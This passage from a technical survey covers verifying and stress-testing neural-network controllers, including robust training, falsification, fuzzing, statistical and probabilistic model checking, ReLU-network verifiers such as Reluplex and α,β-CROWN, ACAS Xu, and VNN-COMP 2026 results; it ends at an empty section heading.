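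Their method extends a standard algorithm with two networks: an actor, which is the controller, and a critic, which predicts the total future reward of an action. At each step, the program surrounds the current state with a box of radius $\epsilon$ that contains every reading the sensors might give. It then computes a set that encloses all the actions the actor could choose for those readings. The set has the form

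$$\{\,c+G\beta \;:\; \beta\in[-1,1]^q\,\}$$

where $c$ is the centre and each of the $q$ columns of the matrix $G$ is a direction in which the set extends. Such a set is called a zonotope. A linear layer of the network transforms $c$ and $G$ exactly, while an activation function adds new columns to cover the error of approximating its curve or kink. For a controller with one output, training then increases

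$$Q(s,c)-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\ln w$$

where $Q(s,c)$ is the critic's prediction for the central action, $w$ is the width of the action set, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term improves performance as usual, and the second pulls the outer actions towards the centre.

Suppose a position reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 m either way. If the thrust changes by 5 newtons per metre, the possible readings produce thrusts that span 1 newton. If it changes by 0.5 newtons per metre, the thrusts span only 0.1 newton. With the penalty, the gentler response scores higher unless the sharper one earns enough extra reward to offset the difference.

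In tests on small navigation, quadrotor and pendulum tasks, tools could verify the set-trained controllers for sensor errors up to nine times larger than they could for controllers trained in other ways. Wendl and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm looks for the most harmful sensor error at each step. The resulting controllers did better under the attack used to train them, but their provable worst-case reward was no better than with standard training.

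The extra robustness made some controllers more cautious. In the one-dimensional quadrotor task, the most robust controller reached its target height later than the others, and its guaranteed reward was lower when sensor errors were small. On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 2.4 seconds without computing sets, 4.4 seconds when the program computed them for the actor alone, and 12.4 seconds when it computed them for the critic as well.

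The competition's navigation benchmark tests whether such training helps a range of verification tools. A robot starts near the point $(3, 3)$ and must be within 0.5 of the origin along each axis after six seconds, without entering a square obstacle directly between its starting point and the origin. The controller acts every 0.2 seconds. The benchmark provides two networks for this task, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. One comes from standard training and the other, called robust, from set-based training.

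| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 412 s | verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified in 135 s | verified in 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result listed | verified in 33 s |

Most of the reduction in verification time comes from splitting the starting set less. CROWN-Reach split it into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. The robust controller was about 180 times faster to verify with CORA but only six times faster with CROWN-Reach. CORA's developers also devised the training method and implemented it in CORA, so the other tools' results are better evidence that the benefit extends beyond CORA. The benchmark contains only one pair of networks, and another training run could give a different speedup. Wendl and colleagues timed the tools on a similar pair and obtained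 similar figures.

A robust controller can still violate its requirement. In the competition's double pendulum benchmark, three tools falsified the controller labelled "more robust" within six seconds. Two of them verified the "less robust" one, though against a requirement that allows a wider range of movement.

### Training with a verifier in the loop

The width penalty does not depend on where the unsafe states are. A more direct approach is to run the verifier during training and use its results to adjust the controller.

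The simplest method is to retrain on counterexamples. In a second project on the docking task, Mandal and colleagues trained a controller together with a certificate, a function whose properties imply that the deputy docks safely. Whenever Marabou found a state that violated one of the required properties, they added it to the training data with extra weight and trained again, until no counterexamples remained.

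Retraining can remove one failure and introduce another, because every update changes the network's weights and may alter its actions in distant states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair* compares retraining with its own method of local repairs on a task in which a car follows another at constant speed. Five controllers passed verification after retraining on the failures a verifier had found and on safe examples from the original controller. However, their output changed in about 97 percent of cases, against 8 percent with local repairs. Both methods received the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, which is rarely known. When retraining had only the definition of a crash, 200,000 further steps did not make any of the controllers safe in every simulated run.

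A verifier can also produce a training signal when it finds no counterexample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, compute the reachable set of the current controller and measure its distance $d$ from the unsafe set. If the two overlap, $d$ is negative and equals the size of the overlap. A second measure does the reverse for the goal. Verifiers of this kind provide no derivatives, so the program shifts the controller's parameters $\theta$ slightly in both directions, computes a reachable set each time, and estimates the slope:

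$$\nabla_\theta d \approx \frac{d_{\theta+p}-d_{\theta-p}}{2p}$$

The program then moves the parameters in the direction that increases the reachable set's distance from the unsafe set and its overlap with the goal. When training ends, the safety proof is already complete. Proving that the controller reaches the goal requires another search, because an overlap shows only that some states in the reachable set lie in the goal. The program looks for a part of the starting set from which every run reaches the goal. Each update requires at least two reachable-set computations, and the experiments covered only a linear model of car following and a simple nonlinear oscillator.

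Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, avoid the repeated shifts by using a verifier with differentiable bounds. Their training combines the ordinary reward, a penalty for unsafe states in simulation and a penalty based on the computed bounds. Bounds over 50 steps of an untrained controller would usually be too loose to be useful, so training follows a curriculum that starts with a short horizon and lengthens it as verification succeeds. Training for a later step can undo the safety of an earlier one, so the program stores the parts of the starting set that led to violations or near-violations and keeps training on them.

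If no single controller works for every starting state, the program keeps the current controller for the states where it is verified and trains another for the rest. In five tasks with simulated cars and drones, the verified horizons were up to ten times longer than with earlier methods, without a significant loss of reward. The proofs use a neural network as the model of the plant, so applying them to a real drone would also require a bound on that model's error.

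Some methods do the verification before training. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021), a program divides the states and the possible controllers into groups and works out which controllers are safe in each group of states. Training then chooses only among the safe controllers. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) train the network behind a shield they have already verified, so the proof does not involve the network.

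### One action for each cell of the state space

Another option is to choose a type of controller that a verifier can evaluate exactly. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) introduced a way to train controllers that can be verified without over-approximating the network. These controllers divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and output the same action everywhere within a cell.

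*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) builds such a controller from lookup tables. The controller compares each input with 63 fixed thresholds and records a 1 for every threshold the input reaches and a 0 for the others. With four inputs, these thresholds would divide the input space into $64^4$, or about 17 million, cells. Two layers of small tables then process the recorded bits. Each table reads six bits and returns one, so 64 stored bits describe it completely. For each action, the controller counts the 1s in a group of final bits and converts the count into a command.

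Training uses an approximate gradient because a table's output jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope. The finished controller is a digital circuit with no weight multiplications.

To follow the closed loop, a verifier splits the reachable set at cell boundaries, looks up the exact action for each piece, and applies the equations of motion. For example, if a set of speeds crosses a threshold at 0.15 m/s, the part below may receive a thrust of −0.3 newtons and the part above −0.5. The number of pieces can grow quickly, so the verifier may merge pieces that land in the same cell into one box. The merging and the bounds on the motion still introduce over-approximation, but evaluating the network adds none.

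*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair* applies this to docking. Its three table-based controllers earned rewards between 2.99 and 3.07, compared with 3.10 for the competition's tanh network. In their final versions, all three provably keep the deputy within the speed limit until it docks, from a starting region larger than the competition's. The analysis covered more than 850 steps of the control loop, compared with 40 in the competition. One controller passed unchanged, in about 23 minutes. The other two passed after repairs to 5 and 3,309 of their several hundred million cells.

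These results cannot be credited to the type of controller alone, because the paper also uses its own verifier. This verifier runs on a graphics processor and uses bounds designed for this benchmark, whereas the competition's tools are general-purpose.

For harder tasks, there is evidence about how well these controllers perform but not about whether they can be verified. Kresse and Lampert trained ten controllers for each of five simulated walking and running robots and compared their total rewards with those of ordinary networks. The median reward was about the same or higher in four tasks, including a humanoid with 376 inputs. In the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the median was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks. Increasing the number of tables per layer from 1,024 to 16,384 and using finer thresholds raised it to 10,300. Finer thresholds also make the cells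 smaller, which gives a verifier more pieces to check. Training takes much more computation than running the finished circuit, so for now it is feasible only in simulation.

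## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Searching for failures before attempting a proof makes sense. A simulated run takes between a fraction of a second and tens of seconds, whereas a proof attempt can take hours and still end in "unknown". A single confirmed failure also rules out a proof, as the unsafe runs from the full 130 m circle did for the competition's docking controller. To confirm a failure, engineers replay the run and check that the specification allows its starting state and disturbances.

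### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a counterexample by repeated simulation. After each run, a program computes the robustness, or smallest margin, which for the docking speed limit is

$$\rho=\min_{t}\;\bigl(0.2+2n\,d_t-v_t\bigr)$$

where $d_t$ is the deputy's distance from the chief and $v_t$ its speed at time $t$. A run whose closest call was 0.28 m/s under a limit of 0.30 m/s scores 0.02. The program then changes the starting state or the disturbances to get a lower score. Pass-or-fail results would give it no direction, because almost all runs pass.

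*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within 20 seconds, a score of about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which violates the limit and scores about −0.2. Random inputs rarely come close, because several throttle settings must be near their maximum while the brake is near zero. In ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each, random sampling never found a violation.

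The score usually has kinks and many local minima, so falsification tools use search methods that need no derivatives. Simulated annealing varies the current input and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local minimum. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next run. The tool FReaK fits a linear model to the simulator, searches that model for an input that causes a violation, and tries the input in the simulator. FReaK had the best result on 20 of the 21 specifications that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues took from the 2025 falsification competition.

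Two of the five systems in that set have neural-network controllers. One controls a steam condenser, and FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after 45 runs on average. Random sampling found none within its 1,500 runs per attempt. On the easiest requirement for the other network, random sampling found a violation in every attempt, after 39 runs on average.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-5-mini, choose the inputs. Its prompt contained the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of earlier runs, including when the margin was smallest. In all ten attempts, it made the car exceed 120 on the first run, presumably because the word "throttle" suggests what to try. It never found the steam condenser's violation within its limit of 100 runs.

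Differences in units can skew the results of any of these methods. If a docking specification limits both speed and distance, the combined score is the smaller of a margin in metres per second and a margin in metres. Speed margins are typically around 0.1 and distance margins around 10, so the score would rarely reflect distance unless engineers rescaled the margins.

### Adaptive stress testing

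With large enough disturbances, almost any system fails. No driver can avoid an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, and a search that finds this collision has not found a fault. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. They need a probability model $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ for the disturbance $x_t$ in each state $s_t$, and they look for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

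$$\prod_{t} p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{among runs that end in a failure.}$$

A second learning agent chooses the disturbances. At each step its reward is $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, so less likely disturbances earn lower rewards. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed and otherwise a penalty equal to the system's distance from failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total reward, provided the bonus is large enough.

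Suppose the thrust errors in the docking task are independent from second to second and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the deputy breaks the speed limit once the errors add up to $5\sigma$. A single error of $5\sigma$ would cause this failure, but so would 25 consecutive errors of $0.2\sigma$, which have a likelihood about 160,000 times higher. Adaptive stress testing would favour the slow drift, which is also the more useful failure to know about.

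Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototype was compiled software with a hidden internal state, so their search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. It follows branches that scored well or that it has seldom tried, completes the encounter with random seeds, and updates the scores along the branch.

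They ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first advisory, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The 18 percent is not a collision rate, because the team started from encounters that were likely to end badly and the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres. The result for the other 82 encounters is unknown, because the search may have missed a collision.

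A variant of adaptive stress testing runs two versions of a system with the same seeds and looks for failures that occur only in the new one, which would be useful after retraining a controller. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) lists deep reinforcement learning as an alternative to tree search. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing had found none.

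### Fuzzing the starting states

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, runs a program on many slightly altered inputs. *MDPFuzz* (2021) applied it to learned controllers by altering the starting state. The fuzzer keeps a pool of starting states, changes one slightly, runs the controller from there and records whether it crashes. It returns promising states to the pool to be changed again.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three learned controllers. Each method had 12 hours per controller, and the team repeated every test five times. An updated version of MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, counting failure to finish the task in time as a crash.

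| Task | Random testing: runs | Random testing: crashes | MDPFuzz: runs | MDPFuzz: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (a weak car must swing its way up a hill) | 626,885 | 5,731 | 446,376 | 5,861 |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) | 444,764 | 8,026 | 359,301 | 11,945 |
| CARLA (driving in simulated city traffic) | 2,377 | 157 | 1,909 | 291 |

On the first two tasks, random testing found more crashes than the other four fuzzers, which spend much of their time selecting the next test. Guided search helped more in CARLA, where a run takes about 18 seconds and 63 numbers can vary. Even there, MDPFuzz's advantage was unreliable, because the number of crashes it found varied by about 55 percent between repetitions.

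The counts also overstate the number of separate faults, because Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differs. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by behavior, those found by MDPFuzz fell into two groups and those found by random testing into about six. These groups may be more useful for fixing the controller than the full list of crashes.

Some altered starting states are impossible for any controller, such as those in which the deputy spacecraft is already moving too fast to brake in time. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if a second, independently trained controller completed the task from the same state. This check removes the impossible cases, but it also discards real failures that the two controllers share.

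Data from training can also guide the search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a predictor to estimate the probability of failure from a given starting state, and it can reuse data from the controller's own training, when failures were more common. The search then tries the states with the highest predicted probability of failure first. Random testing needed 198 times as many runs to find failures in a driving task and 3,100 times as many in a humanoid walking task.

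### Bounds from clean runs

The share of failures in a guided search is not a failure rate, because the search picks difficult cases on purpose. To estimate a rate, engineers draw starting states and disturbances at random from the distribution they expect in operation. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all pass is $(1-p)^N$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is down to 5 percent:

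$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If a controller completes 10,000 runs without failing, its failure rate may still be as high as 0.0003. One controller for the Car2D benchmark could not be certified but completed 1,000 runs without failing, so its failure rate may be as high as 0.003. Showing that a controller fails at most once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At the speeds Kang and colleagues recorded for random testing, those runs would take about two and a half days for MountainCar and 21 months for CARLA on the same server.

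If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval of values for the failure rate $p$ that are compatible with the observed count. The competition's docking controller failed in 48 of 1,000 runs from the 130 m circle, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 3.6 to 6.3 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this method because the usual normal approximation is unreliable near zero. With no failures, the approximation gives a rate of zero with no margin of error, even after only ten runs.

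These bounds depend on the distribution of starting states. Suppose a docking controller fails whenever it starts within 1 m of the chief and never otherwise. If the tests spread their starting positions evenly over a circle of 130 m radius, only one run in 16,900 starts in that area, and 10,000 runs have about a 55 percent chance of missing it. The bound of 0.0003 would be correct for that distribution, but a spacecraft that had to restart its approach from 0.8 m would fail every time. Trying to prove the controller safe over the full circle would have exposed the problem.

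The runs must also be independent. Ten thousand docking runs of 450 steps each count as 10,000 trials, not 4.5 million, because each step depends on the one before. Engineers must finalize the controller before they draw the test runs, as *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) does for its statistical bounds. A controller with a failure rate of 0.0003 has a 5 percent chance of passing 10,000 runs. If a team trains twenty such controllers, tests them all and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

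More runs cannot correct an error in the simulator. If the simulator does not model a flywheel staying unresponsive for 20 seconds, as InnoCube's did not, three million runs without a failure provide no information about that fault.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates small failure rates with fewer runs. It draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for how much more often it appeared than under the real distribution $p$:

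$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a thruster has a constant error that follows a normal distribution, and docking fails if the error exceeds four standard deviations. The probability of failure is about 0.00003, so 10,000 ordinary runs would most likely contain no failure. If engineers shift the centre of the distribution to four standard deviations, half the runs fail, and a failure right at the threshold receives a weight of about 0.0003. The estimate from 10,000 runs then has a standard error of about 2 percent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 70 million runs for the same precision.

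In practice, nobody knows in advance where the failures are, so the cross-entropy method finds a suitable $q$ in stages. It fits $q$ to the worst runs so far, draws new runs from it, and repeats with a stricter definition of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates become less stable when there are several separate kinds of failure. If errors below minus four standard deviations also caused a failure in the thruster example, the shifted distribution would almost never produce them. The estimate would then be half the true value but still appear precise.

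Computing the weights also requires knowing $p$. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have an explicit probability model. Engineers may know how noisy a sensor is, but have no formula for the probability of a particular traffic scene.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking simulates independent runs of a system, checks each one against a temporal-logic formula and counts how many satisfy it. *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) distinguishes testing whether the probability of satisfying the formula is above a threshold from estimating that probability. The formula must have a time limit so that every run gives a definite answer.

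The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. By the formula in *RECREG* (2026), an estimate within $e$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$, needs

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2e^2}$$

runs. For an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, this is about 18,400. For an error of one in a million it is nearly two trillion, far more than the 3 million clean runs above, because the formula has to cover every possible failure rate and not just rates near zero.

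The same check can be part of training. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) first train a controller on a small set of scenarios, each of which fixes a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Their training algorithm, an evolution strategy, makes random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights in the directions that improved the results. They then run a statistical check of the controller on new random scenarios, add any that it fails to the training set, and repeat the cycle until a check finds no failure. This certifies, with 99 percent confidence, that at most 1 percent of scenarios violate the safety requirement or fall below a stated minimum reward. By the formula for clean runs, 459 runs would be enough for one fixed controller, but their procedure requires well over 1,000.

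Curcio and colleagues also applied the safety part of the check to 25 ready-made controllers for simulated walking and hopping robots, and 19 failed. Their own method produced certified controllers for all the tasks they tried, including a humanoid, both with and without 1 percent noise added to the sensors and actuators. Training the humanoid took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or roughly 11,000 processor-hours. Standard methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

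The paper describes these controllers as "formally verified" and the humanoid as guaranteed never to fall, but the certificate permits a fall in one scenario out of a hundred. The repeated checks also weaken the stated confidence. The correctness proof covers only the last check, but each earlier check also had up to a 1 percent chance of passing a bad controller. Over ten checks, the combined chance could approach 10 percent. Dividing the permitted error among the checks would fix this but require more runs.

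### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates a failure probability from a model instead of estimating it from runs. It uses a Markov model, which has a list of states and a probability for each transition that depends only on the current state. The probability $F_k(s)$ of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$ follows from the probabilities for $k-1$ steps:

$$F_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,F_{k-1}(s')$$

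Here $F$ is 1 in every failed state, and $F_0$ is 0 in all others. Suppose the deputy's thruster ignores each command with probability 0.01, and two ignored commands in a row cause a failure. Three states are enough: the last command worked, the last command was ignored, and failed. Applying the formula 450 times gives a failure probability of 4.3 percent for a full approach, with no sampling error. The result is very sensitive to the assumed fault rate. It rises to about 16 percent if the thruster ignores 2 percent of commands.

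*Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) divides the state space into boxes, because a learned controller acts on a continuum of states. A program computes bounds on the network's output to determine which action the controller takes in each box, and splits the box if the bounds allow more than one action. The Markov model then includes the probability that a faulty actuator does not carry out the action. States in the same box can lead to different boxes, so the program assumes the worst outcome at each step. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for every starting state in the box. The bound therefore needs no distribution of starting states, but it still relies on the equations of motion and the fault probabilities.

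Bacci tested the method on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. For the cart, the bound was close to zero over large parts of the starting region. The boxes were necessary because listing individual states to three decimal places took more than five hours once the horizon went beyond six steps. But the number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 intervals for each of the four docking variables, there would be 100 million boxes. A temporal-logic requirement makes the model larger still, because it must also track the automaton's state. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

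## Checking single decisions of the network

Bacci's probabilistic method has to know which actions a network can choose anywhere in a box of states. Network verifiers can work this out by reasoning about all the inputs in a set at once. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Y$, they check whether

$$f(x)\notin Y\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and illustrate it with a robot that chooses between driving forward, turning left and turning right. The network scores each action, and the robot takes the highest-scoring one. Suppose the laser scanner reports an obstacle straight ahead, and each measured distance may be wrong by up to 5 cm. $X$ contains every set of readings within 5 cm of the reported one, and $Y$ contains every output in which "forward" scores at least as high as both turns. If no input in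 $X$ produces an output in $Y$, noise of this size cannot make the robot drive at the obstacle.

For the docking controller, $X$ could be all states within 10 m of the chief, and $Y$ could be all commands above 0.1 newtons along either axis. This check does not use the equations of motion, so engineers can run it with a general-purpose network verifier.

### Exact search

Everything in a ReLU network except the activation functions is linear, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out, and standard solvers handle linear constraints quickly. Verification is difficult because each ReLU neuron can be either active, passing on a positive input, or inactive, outputting zero.

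A very small network is enough to compare the main methods:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

The requirement is $y\le 1.5$. This network computes the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. A verifier has to derive that from the weights.

An exact verifier searches for a violation, here an $x$ with $y>1.5$. If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, then $x\ge 0$ and $y=x$, which is at most 1. In the opposite case, $y=-x$, which is also at most 1. Both neurons can be active, or both inactive, only at $x=0$, where $y=0$. No case allows a violation, so the verifier returns "verified". If the requirement were $y\le 0.8$, the search would find a counterexample such as $x=0.9$.

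Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search through such cases with logical rules and pass the arithmetic to a linear solver. Mixed-integer solvers represent each choice by a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $a$, the constraints are

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\,\delta,\qquad a\le z-l\,(1-\delta)$$

Setting $\delta=1$ forces $a=z$, and $\delta=0$ forces $a=0$. With either kind of solver, the 40 neurons of the redesigned docking network have up to $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) combinations of cases, so a practical solver must rule out most of them without trying each one.

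### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Bounding methods compute an over-approximation of the network's outputs. The simplest method uses interval bounds, which keep only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. In the example, $x$ and $-x$ both lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the method returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, as if $x$ could be 1 and −1 at the same time.

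Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between $l$ and $u$, the ReLU curve lies below the straight line that joins its two end points:

$$\text{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Relaxing the mixed-integer constraints so that $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same line. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the first neuron is at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second at most $(-x+1)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels the $x$ terms and gives $y\le 1$, which proves the requirement without splitting into cases.

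Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays below the curve, so it can serve as a lower bound. Slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons give $y\ge x$ and hence only $y\ge -1$, while equal slopes give $y\ge 0$, the true minimum. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten its bounds.

Because the computed set is an over-approximation, it proves the property if it does not intersect the forbidden set, but an overlap alone is inconclusive. In their account of bounding methods, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as the case where the whole computed set lies inside the forbidden set. In that case every input in $X$ violates the property, but a single bad input is enough to break a requirement. For example, if the requirement is $y\le 0.8$ and the outputs range from 0 to 1, the requirement is false even though most outputs are allowed.

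### Branch and bound

When the bounds leave a property undecided, verifiers split the problem into smaller parts and bound each one, a method called branch and bound. In the example, interval bounds settle the property after one split at $x=0$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so $y\le 1$. The other half works the same way.

A verifier can split either the inputs or the neurons. Splitting inputs suits controllers with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the four docking variables gives 16 boxes, but doing the same with the 39 inputs of InnoCube's controller would give about 550 billion. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. Each split removes the approximation error for that neuron. Once no neuron is left to split, a linear solver can give an exact answer, so the method is complete.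 The verifier also tries individual inputs along the way and stops as soon as one violates the property.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which reduced the memory to less than 3 megabytes. The networks learned from the table rather than by trial and error, but they have the same form as many learned controllers. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the system selects the option with the lowest score.

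Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented Reluplex, the first solver that could prove properties of networks this large. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. On eight simple verification problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Of four general-purpose SMT solvers, two solved none and two solved two each, and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three.

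Reluplex delays the choice between cases for as long as possible. It stores a neuron's value before and after the ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function. In the small example, a search for $y>1.5$ might reach $x=1$ with neuron outputs of 1 and 0.6. The second output should be $\text{ReLU}(-1)=0$. Correcting it lowers $y$ to 1, which is below the required 1.5, so the solver changes another value and continues.

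If the same neuron needs correction five times, Reluplex splits on it. Suppose it splits on the second neuron. In the inactive case, only the first neuron contributes and $y\le 1$. In the active case, $x\le 0$, which forces the first neuron to be inactive, and again $y\le 1$. One split therefore settles both neurons. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 percent of the neurons often settled all the others.

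Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, in about 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the other four. For the eighth property, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the group planned to remove it by retraining.

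The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and it failed for 35 networks. The fault was in the specification, and the group later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

The proof time also depends on the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues tested whether small input changes around a given point could alter the network's advice. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Narrowing the set can therefore make a proof feasible. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe working out which inputs they needed to check before verifying a collision-avoidance network trained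 by reinforcement learning.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "A or B or not C".

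The proof turns any such list into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with the three entries $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes

$$1-\text{ReLU}\bigl(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

This equals 0 if all three entries are false and 1 if at least one is true. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the sum reaches $n$ only if every clause is true. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. If a verifier could decide whether the output can reach $n$ for every network of this kind, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, it could also solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time. A verifier that is this fast on every network can therefore exist only if P = NP.

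NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and trained controllers may be much easier to verify. Even networks built from 3-SAT problems can be manageable. A recent competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved them all.

### The size and speed of current verifiers

That competition was the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, or 94 percent.

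ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Three tools decided all 186 combinations of network and property within the 116-second limit for each, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of them, PyRAT, proved the first property for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each, not counting start-up time. For the eighth property, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in about 0.3 seconds, while Reluplex took 11 hours. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since PyRAT and α,β-CROWN can bound many parts of a problem at once on a graphics processor.

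Splitting is still essential. A baseline tool called SuperSimple, which computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | three tools decided all |
| LinearizeNN (steering an aircraft along a taxiway) | 203,000 | 60 | nine tools decided all |
| Cersyve (safety certificates for control tasks) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | three tools decided all |
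| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a quadrotor controller) | 275 | 80 | two tools decided all, the next best decided 9 |
| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 18 | one tool decided all |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Only two tools could prove anything about the 275-parameter quadrotor network, while four proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of the image classifier, which is about 500,000 times larger. The range of inputs and the number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive within that range often matter more. The best tool decided 38 of 60 instances on a set of image classifiers that the organisers chose partly because α,β-CROWN had struggled with them.

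The runner-up, vibecheck, decided 3,108 instances in the main track with no wrong answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

### Errors in verifiers

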